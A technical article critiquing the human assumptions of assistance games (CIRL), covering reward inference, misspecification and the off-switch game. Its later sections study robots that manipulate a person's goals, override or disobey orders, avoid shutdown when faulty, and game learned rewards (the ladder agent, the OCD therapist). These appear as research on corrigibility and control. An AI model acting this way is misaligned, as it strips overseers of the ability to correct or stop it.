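# Critiques of the Assistance Game Framework's Assumptions About Humans

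## Assistance games and what they assume about people

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine that work towards the same goal. Only the person knows the goal at the start, so the machine has to learn it from what the person does, and the machine scores well only when the person does. Four computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the model its standard form in 2016 and called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). One of them, Stuart Russell, has since proposed it as a foundation for AI systems that remain under human control however capable they become. Critics mostly object to the framework's assumptions about the person rather than those about the machine. Some of the strongest critiques come from the framework's own developers.

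*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) introduces the problem with a coffee-making robot. Each morning a person picks a drink from a menu and the robot makes it. People who have not yet had their coffee sometimes choose badly, so a robot that has watched many mornings could do better by correcting their mistakes than by simply obeying. But suppose the person usually likes rich drinks and sometimes orders a lighter one to stay within a weekly calorie budget, which the robot cannot observe. A robot whose model leaves out the budget will treat the lighter orders as mistakes and eventually serve only rich drinks. The robot's learning depends on its designers' assumptions about the person as well as on the person's orders.

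In the book *Human Compatible* (2019) Russell proposed three principles for machines of this kind, and he restates them in the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

1. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour.

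Russell contrasts this with what he calls the standard model of AI, in which designers write down a fixed objective and the machine optimizes it. In his view, the standard model fails because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. The principles use "behaviour" and "preferences" in broad senses. Russell (2022) explains in *If We Succeed* that "behaviour" covers choices, commands and requests, as well as inaction, artifacts and social structures. "Preferences" are a person's rankings of lotteries over complete futures, meaning gambles in which each possible outcome is an entire future of the world.

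### The building blocks

The formal model extends a standard tool for planning under uncertainty, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to a decision-maker, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on earlier states or actions. The reward function assigns a number to each combination of state and action, such as 1 for making a good cup of coffee and −1 for spilling it. A policy is a rule that selects an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

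The best policy has the highest expected sum of rewards, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 every morning forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the discounted total the decision-maker can expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

Reinforcement learning finds a good policy from experience of rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function behind observed behaviour, on the assumption that the behaviour is optimal or nearly so. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in applying this directly to a household robot. First, a robot that adopts a coffee drinker's inferred reward as its own will try to get coffee for itself. Second, a person who makes coffee efficiently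 while the robot watches is a worse teacher than one who explains the steps, shows where the spare supplies are, and lets the robot ask about the button with the steam symbol. Standard inverse reinforcement learning doesn't account for this kind of teaching, so the paper models the interaction as a two-player game.

### The 2016 definition

A CIRL game is a tuple M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩, where the superscripts H and R stand for the human and the robot.

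| Symbol | Meaning | In the coffee example |
|---|---|---|
| S | the set of world states | what is in the kitchen, which drinks are ready |
| Aᴴ | the human's actions | order a drink, pour one away, explain something |
| Aᴿ | the robot's actions | brew, ask, wait |
| T(s′ \| s, aᴴ, aᴿ) | the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | how likely the machine is to jam |
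| Θ | the set of possible reward parameters θ | different weights on taste and calories |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | the reward, a real number | how good this morning was for a person with weights θ |
| P₀(s₀, θ) | the prior: a probability distribution over the first state and θ | how common each set of weights is |
| γ | the discount factor | how much next week counts today |

The game begins with a starting state and a θ drawn at random from P₀. Only the human observes θ. At every step, both players observe the state and choose an action. They then see each other's actions and receive the same reward. The robot's policy depends on past states and actions but not past rewards, so the robot cannot use those rewards to infer θ.

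Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe Θ as a set of "possible static reward parameters, only observed by H". Much of their mathematics depends on this description. Because θ never changes and is the only thing one player knows and the other does not, the robot can summarize the history of play as its current probability distribution over θ. The authors prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on that distribution and the present state, and that finding such a pair is exponentially easier than solving team problems with private information in general.

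### How choices become evidence

The robot learns by Bayesian updating. It starts from the prior. After each human action, it multiplies the probability of every candidate θ by the probability that a person with that θ would have acted that way, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Calculating that second probability requires a human model, an assumption about how a person with a given reward behaves.

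The usual choice is Boltzmann rationality, which Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trace to work by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce in 1959. Better actions are exponentially more likely, but mistakes occur:

P(a) ∝ exp(βQ(a))

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the choices approach optimal. Suppose a latte is worth 1 to someone and a black coffee 0. With β = 1 the two weights are e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e⁰ = 1, so the person orders the latte with probability 2.72/3.72, about 73 percent. With β = 3 the probability is about 95 percent.

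Suppose the robot considers only two hypotheses, that the person prefers lattes or that the person prefers black coffee, with the same values as before and even odds between them. One latte order raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 73 percent if the robot's model has β = 1, and to 95 percent if it has β = 3, because with a higher β the designers assume a more reliable person. After nine lattes and one black coffee, even the model with β = 1 gives odds of about 3,000 to 1 for lattes, and the robot treats the black coffee as a mistake. However many mornings it observes, the robot cannot learn that the person prefers lattes except when the calorie budget is tight, because that is not one of its hypotheses.

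A robot can also make mistakes by assuming that people are more reliable than they are. In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how close to optimal the robot expected the human to be. The robot lost the least reward at intermediate settings. When it expected near-random behaviour, it learned nothing from the human's actions. When it expected perfection, it could not distinguish between the many different rewards that predicted the same path. In a simpler example from Russell, a machine that assumes the loser of a chess game is perfectly rational might conclude that the loser wanted to lose.

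Their office-supplies example shows what the game adds to this kind of inference. A person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ anywhere between 0 and 1. If θ = 0.49, the person slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person who ignores the robot makes two staples. A robot that expects people to ignore it concludes that staples matter much more and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead gives up 0.02 by making one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is a gain of 4.1.

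In an optimal solution, people choose actions partly for their immediate benefit and partly for what the robot will infer from them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the person as acting pedagogically and the robot as interpreting pragmatically, which means the robot reads each action as one the person chose in order to inform it.

### The assumptions, one by one

Several results make the framework attractive. For example, a robot that is uncertain about a person's preferences has an incentive to let the person switch it off. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) said that people would be happy with what a machine does when it solves the game, and that he thought this was provable "under certain assumptions". The framework makes eight assumptions about people. Most are in the tuple or the rules of play, one comes from the choice of human model, and one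 is outside the mathematics.

The tuple includes a function R that, given θ, assigns a single real number to any situation. This assumes that a reward exists and that the person either prefers one of any two outcomes, however unlike, or is indifferent between them. The justification comes from decision theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. One condition is transitivity, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. A CIRL game starts from the function and assumes the conditions hold.

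The definition also holds the reward fixed. The transition function T changes the state of the world but not θ, so neither player can change what the person wants. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, kept the word "static" even as they generalized other parts of the model. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, let the preference differ from one round to the next. But in their main results, the whole sequence of preferences is set before play begins, so it cannot respond to anything the assistant does.

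In the basic game, the human also knows the reward completely, because the rules have the human observe θ at the outset. Russell (2017) put the word "knows" in quotation marks on slides for a conference talk. In some variants, people learn what they like by trial and error, and Hadfield-Menell devotes a chapter to one of these.

Common payoff means that the same function R scores both players. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this a key property of the model, since it gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn without anyone having to add these as goals. It also distinguishes the model from economists' accounts of employment, in which the employee has their own desires. In CIRL, any misalignment comes only from the robot's lack of information. The game has no third party, such as a manufacturer with its own interests.

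The human and the robot are separate players, each with its own actions and policy, and θ belongs to the human alone. The robot can affect the state of the world and what the human sees happen in it, but none of its actions can change the human's reward or way of deciding.

Both players know the game they are in and share the prior P₀. In the original version, they also see the full state and each other's moves, while Emmons and colleagues let each player see only part of the state. The idea of an optimal pair of policies adds a stronger assumption, because such a pair is the best the two could achieve if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ. Some games have several optimal pairs, much as a country can drive on the left or on the right, and a robot built for one convention may misinterpret a person following another. The 2016 paper left this coordination problem to future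 work.

The tuple that defines an assistance game does not include the assumption critics attack most often, that the human plays near-optimally. The definition allows the human's policy to be any function of θ and the history, including a foolish one. A researcher assumes optimal play, including optimal teaching, when solving the game by computing an optimal pair of policies. Hadfield-Menell acknowledges "lots of evidence" that game theory does not predict human behaviour perfectly. Researchers can instead fix a human model first and compute the robot's best response to it.

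Laidlaw and colleagues took the second route when they trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. They compared eight models of the human builder, keeping the rules of the building game the same. Two models pursued the reward almost optimally, one of them by approximating Boltzmann rationality. Three imitated recordings of five real players, and three combined imitation with planning. The team kept one of the combined models.

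The last assumption, that preferences are the right target, comes from Russell's first principle; the formal definition of the game does not require θ to stand for a preference. Laidlaw and colleagues note that for a coding assistant, θ could be a set of tests that the finished program must pass. Russell's 2017 slides had the robot maximize human "values", a word he later replaced with "preferences". He explains the change in a passage of *Human Compatible* that Gardels reprints in *Human-Compatible AI*. People thought "values" meant a moral code that Russell wanted to install in machines, but he meant it in a technical sense, close to utility, which applies to a choice of pizza as much as to the survival of humanity. He wants machines to predict, for each person separately, which life that person would prefer. Whether giving people what they prefer is the same as acting well for them is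 a question for moral philosophy, and a CIRL game is well defined whatever the answer.

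## Proofs about inferring a reward from behaviour

The robot in an assistance game infers what a person wants from what the person does. Even with unlimited data, how much it can learn this way depends on its model of how the person chooses. If the robot knows exactly how the person's choices depend on the reward, the remaining ambiguity is mostly harmless, but if it knows nothing about that dependence, observation doesn't rule out any reward.

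### When the human model is correct

A reward is identifiable if unlimited observation of behaviour would single it out. Even a correct model of the human does not make the reward identifiable. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with a discount factor of 0.9 gains 900 in reward for entering the kitchen, loses 1,000 on leaving, and loses 100 for every extra step spent inside. If they leave one step after entering, the loss is worth 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 at the moment of entering, which cancels the gain. The gains and losses cancel for longer visits too. They never influence what the person does, so no observer can tell whether they are part of the reward.

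Computer scientists call changes of this kind potential shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the standard theorem that, for a common variant of the Boltzmann model, behaviour identifies the reward only up to such changes, however rich the data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem to more general sets of states and actions, including continuous ones.

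This ambiguity matters little as long as nothing else changes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, point out that all the rewards compatible with a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour rank the available policies in the same order. A robot will therefore help equally well whichever of these rewards it uses. In a new environment the rankings can diverge, though watching the person in several environments helps. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that sufficiently different environments guarantee a reward that transfers, even if part of it stays unidentified. The problem is harder with two players. According to *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), exact recovery can be impossible with data from a single fixed pair of policies, so the paper's goal is instead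 a reward that leads to approximately the same strategic behaviour.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the observer knows the human model. They describe a person as a pair made up of a reward R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which is a function that turns a reward into a policy. The planner accounts for all of the person's skill, biases and lapses. A pair fits an observed policy π if p(R) = π. To isolate the problem, they assume the observer knows π perfectly. Their first theorem is that every reward fits every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and returns π.

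Consider a dieter who buys fruit rather than cake at the supermarket but eats cake at office parties. At least four pairs fit.

| Planner | Reward | What a helpful robot would do |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-willed: plans well but gives in to food within reach | Health matters more than the taste of cake | Keep cake out of reach |
| Fully rational | 1 for fruit at the supermarket, 1 for cake at a party, 0 otherwise | Bring cake to parties |
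| Fully anti-rational: always picks the worst option | −1 for fruit at the supermarket, −1 for cake at a party, 0 otherwise | Take the cake away at parties and put it in the shopping basket |
| Indifferent: acts the same way whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |

All four pairs predict every one of the dieter's choices, so more observations can't favour one pair over another, even in other environments. Most people would still choose the weak-willed reading. The rational, anti-rational and indifferent pairs can be constructed for any policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann call these three degenerate.

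When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the dieter's choices is 10,000 bits long. Any planner and reward that fit the dieter's behaviour also reproduce those choices when run together, so no such pair can be much shorter than 10,000 bits. The rational pair comes close to this minimum because it needs only the same program and two short instructions, one to give a reward of 1 to whatever the program picks and one to pick the option with the highest reward. The weak-willed pair also has to specify how much of each lapse is weakness and how much is enjoyment. If that takes another 500 bits, a learner that prefers simplicity will conclude that the dieter never makes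 mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible pairs need this extra information. They support the conjecture with evidence that judgements about irrationality vary. For example, Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so a particular verdict on someone's mistakes contains information that the behaviour does not. Another of their results, which doesn't depend on the conjecture, is that a preference for simplicity can't reliably separate what a person wants from its exact opposite. Suppose we reverse the reward in the weak-willed pair so that the dieter wants to be ill, and reverse the planner so that it pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The two reversals cancel, so the choices stay the same, and the description grows by only a few bits.

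Both results depend on the computer language used to measure length. Someone could invent a language in which the correct pair has the shortest description, but they would have to know the correct pair already. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

These results are consistent with the mathematics of assistance games, in which the designers supply the planner in the form of a human model, but they mean that the designers cannot get the planner from data alone. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had made a similar point in 2015 with what he called the easy goal inference problem. The problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given a table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations and a computer with unlimited speed and memory. Christiano considered it wide open. Better prediction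 doesn't help, because a perfect predictor can only imitate the person. To do better than the person, a machine needs a model of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. This model of errors, he wrote, "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". He thought simple error models were good enough in narrow domains such as driving, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

Armstrong's *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* applies the argument to assistance games. He objects that CIRL wrongly assumes that people know θ and that they are perfectly rational, or noisily rational in one specific way. In his example, the robot can manipulate the person, perhaps with propaganda or drugs, into pursuing different goals. An outsider would say that the person's real goals are the original ones and that manipulation interferes with them. But a robot that assumes its human is rational and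 knows θ can explain the person's behaviour with a single reward, which favours the original goals before manipulation and the new ones after it. The robot can then choose whichever goals are easier to satisfy.

One commenter on the post called these failings minor, since an AI can hardly be expected to work out what people want if they can't work it out themselves. That reply is fair when the person is confused about their goals, but it doesn't cover Armstrong's example, in which the person had clear goals until the robot interfered.

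People's behaviour is also less informative if we don't assume that they know their reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning to act well. If the robot knows only that the person's average performance approaches the best possible, it can infer the preferred action in each situation but nothing general about how the alternatives compare. The paper proves stronger guarantees for Boltzmann-rational learners, but notes that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to estimate the value of every action correctly, which real learners can't do.

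### Human models that are slightly wrong

Designers have to supply a model of human behaviour, and no such model is exactly right, so it matters which errors an inference method can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for the standard models. In their set-up, one model generates the person's behaviour and the learner assumes another. The learner then infers a reward that would explain the behaviour if its assumed model were true.

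A learner that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no error in that assumption. One that assumes Boltzmann rationality still finds a reward with the right optimal policies if the person takes every action some of the time and the best action most often. This condition allows many kinds of random error, but it excludes the dieter under the weak-willed reading, who regularly picks the worse option at parties. If the learner also has to rank all the other policies correctly, the only error it tolerates is a wrong value of β, the number that measures how reliably people choose.

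Neither guarantee holds if there is an error in the discount factor or in the probabilities of what happens next. Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that any error in the discount factor, however small, can make the inferred reward nearly unrelated to the true one. The distance between the two rewards can be 0.5 on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1. In 2022 Skalse and Abate had presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward.

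The kitchen payments show why. Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and the person's is really 0.91. At 0.9 the payments cancel out, so the learner may include them in the reward it infers. At 0.91 the charge of 1,000 for leaving is worth 910 on entry, and every visit appears to cost the person 10. If the payments are a thousand times larger, every visit appears to cost 10,000, and a robot that acts on this reward will keep the person out of the kitchen. Published estimates of how people discount the future differ by far more than 0.9 and 0.91 do.

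These are worst cases, and a designer could reasonably rule out enormous bonuses for entering kitchens. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward.

Another of their theorems shows that small errors in the observed behaviour itself can produce a distance close to 1, but a distance that large doesn't always mean a serious mistake. For example, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 who values a latte 0.001 more than a black coffee orders the latte 50.025 percent of the time. A tiny error in that figure can reverse the inferred preference, but being served the wrong drink leaves this person only 0.001 worse off. The danger is greater if β is wrong, because a wrong β preserves the ranking of policies but not how much better one is than another. Someone with β = 0.0001, who chooses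 almost at random, would place the same orders if they valued the latte 10 more than the black coffee.

### Means mistaken for ends

People often choose something for what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If Alice enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook more of them, but if she dislikes them and eats them to stay healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream. In the second case, philosophers call health a terminal goal, because Alice wants it for its own sake, and eating vegetables an instrumental goal.

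The paper shows that confusing the two even slightly can be disastrous. Its main example has three states:

- **A waiting state** worth 0, which an agent trying to move on leaves only after a long time.
- **An instrumental state** worth −1, where the agent can stay or move on.
- **A goal state** with a large reward, which leads straight back to the waiting state.

Suppose the average wait is 100 steps and the goal is worth 100. An agent that keeps moving completes a cycle in 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the instrumental state 5 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, cycling earns about 1.03 per step and staying in the instrumental state earns 5. The agent therefore stays there forever and earns −1 per step under the person's actual reward, which is the worst possible result.

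A common method of learning from human feedback can produce this error. It shows people pairs of short clips of behaviour and assumes they prefer the clip with more reward in it. But people also consider what is likely to happen after the clip ends. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of single steps from the same starting point, the method learns the long-term value of each state and treats it as the immediate reward. They see the same pattern in an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high on the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps asking patients to resist their compulsions for a minute and never builds up to longer periods, because a cured patient would stop earning it rewards.

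The theorem about severe failure covers only the three-state example, and the authors expect their definition of the confusion to be too strict for most real cases. The usual human model in an assistance game also avoids the basic mistake, because it assumes people choose by Q-values, which include later rewards. But to calculate Q-values, the robot has to know what people expect to happen. If Alice overestimates the health benefits of vegetables and the robot assumes her beliefs are accurate, it may still conclude that she likes the taste.

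### Adding assumptions and evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. The impossibility result applies to people too, so they must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and propose building them into machines.

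An obvious assumption to try is that people are nearly rational. This excludes the anti-rational dieter and the dieter who wants to be ill, but not the fully rational dieter. A further assumption, such as that cake is worth the same to the dieter everywhere, would exclude that one too. But this assumption could be false, because some people do enjoy cake more in company.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving around small grids, including short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones, half of them with added random errors. One method trained a neural network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the reward in 1,000 others. Another was given no rewards and started from a model of a rational person, which it then adjusted.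 They scored each method by the share of the maximum reward that an agent could earn by planning with the inferred reward.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the person is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learn biases from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn biases and rewards together, starting from a rational model | 86.4% |
| Learn both together with no rational starting point | 2.6% |

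The last row shows the impossibility result in practice, since the method learned almost nothing useful without an assumption about rationality. Learning the biases did better on average than assuming a wrong model, but the neural network was an imprecise planner. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact planning method scored 98.1 percent, while the network trained on known rewards scored 86.9 percent. Better networks could narrow that gap. A more basic limitation is that someone has to specify what people want in the training tasks, which is itself a normative assumption. The method also requires people to have the same biases in the new tasks as in the old ones.

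Knowing a person's bias can even make their reward easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whatever rewards lie beyond it, while an optimist heads for the larger one and so reveals which reward is larger.

Another reply is that people can say what they want. This helps a lot in everyday life, but it doesn't escape the argument, because Christiano's table already includes everything the person would say. A dieter who eats cake and then says "I wish I hadn't eaten that" may be weak-willed, or may enjoy both eating cake and complaining about it afterwards. A robot can use the statement only if it assumes that people's statements about their wishes are usually true. This assumption is much simpler than a full list of human biases, and it is safe in most cases. It is weakest where people's accounts of themselves are unstable, and Armstrong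 and Mindermann cite evidence that people's answers about their values can change with the order of the questions.

They also consider looking inside the decision-maker. In their example, Alice calls rather than folds in a poker game against Bob. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want Bob to win and think he has the better hand because he seems confident. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same move. Reading the procedure Alice follows would reveal which reward she has only if the reader already knew what each part of it meant, and nobody knows that for a human brain.

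Data can at least show that a human model is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives an exact test of whether any utility function and information cost could explain a set of choices, assuming the person maximizes utility minus the cost of acquiring information. If the choices pass, a whole set of utility functions and costs fits them.

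In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether a machine can detect a bias by acting rather than just watching. Their simulated people choose repeatedly among options with unknown success rates and learn from the results. Suppose a diner notices only half of all good meals and chooses between two restaurants that serve a good meal 80 and 60 percent of the time. This diner behaves exactly like an accurate one whose restaurants serve a good meal 40 and 30 percent of the time. An observer who sees only the choices can only guess which diner it is watching.

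Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what people already believe. People with this bias discount bad results from an option they trust. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can expose the bias by making a trusted option fail many times in a row, since an accurate person abandons the option while a biased one keeps choosing it. The test doesn't work on the diner who misses half of the good meals, because a run of bad meals looks the same to that diner as to an accurate one. It also leaves the person worse off, because the observer deliberately spoils their choices, and it requires precise models of both kinds of person in advance. It is still unknown whether watching alone could ever reveal confirmation bias.

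## Proofs about deferring to a person who makes mistakes

A robot that has learned someone's preferences imperfectly may still be safe if it lets that person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves that a robot has an incentive to let the person stop it if it is uncertain what the person wants and the person is rational. The incentive shrinks as the person makes more mistakes, and a confident enough robot has no reason to defer.

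### The off-switch game

A robot is considering an action, such as booking a holiday for its owner. It moves first and can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action is worth U to the person, who knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over U. Switching off is worth 0. As in any assistance game, both players receive the same payoff.

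Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U over the robot's distribution. A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better than both if U could be positive or negative under the robot's distribution.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting without waiting has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If the robot waits, the person blocks the action when U is −10, so waiting has an expected value of 6. The gain of 4 is the value of the information in the person's decision. The proof uses the same reasoning as a standard theorem that free information never has negative expected value.

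This works only if the person's decision depends on U. If lightning sometimes triggers the switch at random, the robot learns nothing from a shutdown and does better to disable the switch. A robot that is already certain of U also learns nothing from the person, so it is indifferent about asking a rational person and prefers not to ask anyone who might get the answer wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not show the toddler a big red off switch.

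### How often the person can be wrong

Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. If U is +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, the two main options are worth:

- **Acting:** 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)
- **Waiting:** 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

When p is at least 0.5, acting is at least as good as switching off, so the robot should wait only if 10(p − e) is greater than 10(2p − 1). This simplifies to e < 1 − p.

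| Robot's confidence p | Value of acting | Value of waiting if e = 0 | Value of waiting if e = 0.2 | Waiting is best if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 0.01 |

A robot that acts expects to be wrong with probability 1 − p, so in this example it defers only to people who are wrong less often than that. An overconfident robot can therefore override people it should defer to. If the evidence justifies only p = 0.6 but the robot believes p = 0.99, it will override a person who is right 95 percent of the time. It will then earn 2 on average, when deferring would have earned it 5.5.

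The threshold is less strict when a bad action would do much more harm than a good one would do good. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) models a fallible person as someone who is rational with some probability and otherwise pursues the opposite of their own interests. With only two options, such a person sometimes picks the wrong one. The paper shows that the robot's best choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average value of a good action and of a bad one, and the person's chance of deciding correctly in each case. Deferring beats acting if the harm the person would correctly prevent is greater than the benefit they would mistakenly block.

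For example, suppose an action gains 1 with probability 0.99 and loses 50 with probability 0.01. A person who blocks a fifth of the good actions and allows a tenth of the bad ones gives up an expected gain of 0.99 × 0.2 × 1, or about 0.2, and prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.9 × 50 = 0.45. The robot should defer, even though this person is wrong about 20% of the time and the robot would be wrong only 1% of the time if it always acted.

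People may also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume this when they model the person as Boltzmann-rational. With β = 0.3, such a person decides wrongly about 5 percent of the time when the action is worth +10 or −10, and about 43 percent of the time when it is worth +1 or −1. A robot that is 90 percent sure the action is good should therefore ask the person in the high-stakes case but not in the low-stakes one. This assumption is convenient for the theory because it makes people most reliable when it matters most. It does not fit the toddler, or an adult facing an important decision too complicated to understand.

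For this kind of person, and a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting compared with the better of the other two options is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the person's decisions depending on U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. If people were on average more likely to allow worse actions, this term would be negative and the robot would never defer. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random.

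Designers could strengthen the robot's incentive to defer by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but this would make the robot less useful. In the paper's simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Robots that take orders

The off-switch game has only one decision, but *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a long series of them. In each round the person orders an action, and the robot either follows the order or does something else. The robot learns the reward parameter θ from the orders, so it may eventually know the person's preferences well enough to correct a bad order.

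"Should Robots be Obedient?" (Milli et al., 2017) proves that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. With anyone else, it does better on average by sometimes disobeying, and in the long run it follows only the orders that are optimal. Its advantage over a robot that always obeys is largest with the least rational people, although it also takes longer to learn from them because their orders are noisier.

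These results assume that the robot has the right model of the person. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots with the wrong list of features, which are the properties of an action that the person cares about, such as taste or calories. Robots with missing features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a robot that obeyed every order. The coffee robot that does not know about the calorie budget has this fault. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still achieved the full benefit of autonomy in the end, so it is safer to give a robot too many features than too few.

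A wrong estimate of β, the person's reliability, does less damage, at least for some robots. A robot that acts on the single θ that makes the person's orders most probable behaves the same way whatever β it assumes, because a wrong β doesn't change how it ranks the options. It is also at least as likely to follow a person's first order as any other robot that acts on an estimate of θ. The theoretically optimal robot combines the orders with a prior over θ, and a wrong β does change its behaviour, so the robot that is best when its model is correct is not always the safest when the model contains errors.

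Milli and colleagues used this early obedience to design a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for the first ten rounds. It then checks how often an estimate based on a first order would have led it to follow that order. If it would not have done so nearly every time, some features are probably missing, and the robot goes on obeying. In simulations, the test improved the robot's results when features were missing and did no harm when they were complete. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually judge for themselves which orders to follow, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

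### When the designers make a mistake

An off switch is most useful when something has gone wrong with the robot itself. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that uncertainty about θ may not help in that case. In Carey's main example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ. The parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth 2 or −50. There is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, in which case the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ and gets 2 or 54.

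The faulty robot is uncertain about θ and learns about it from the person's orders. But it prefers the risky action whatever it learns, so no order can change its choice. In half of these cases θ is 1, which means a 5 percent chance of losing 50, or an average loss of 2.5. Since the person can never gain more than 2, the expected result is negative whatever orders they give.

Adding an off switch makes no difference if the robot decides whether to obey it, but a rule that forces the robot to shut down on command helps. The person can order the safe action, then shut the robot down if it starts on the risky one. This strategy earns 1 in the 90 percent of cases where the robot works properly and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. However, a faulty robot will avoid situations in which the rule applies if it can.

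Carey considers rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward makes even a correctly programmed robot shut down, so nobody benefits. A reward equal to what the robot expects to gain by continuing works if the robot loses something by avoiding the switch, but fails if the robot gains even slightly from avoiding it, for example by reusing the switch's hardware.

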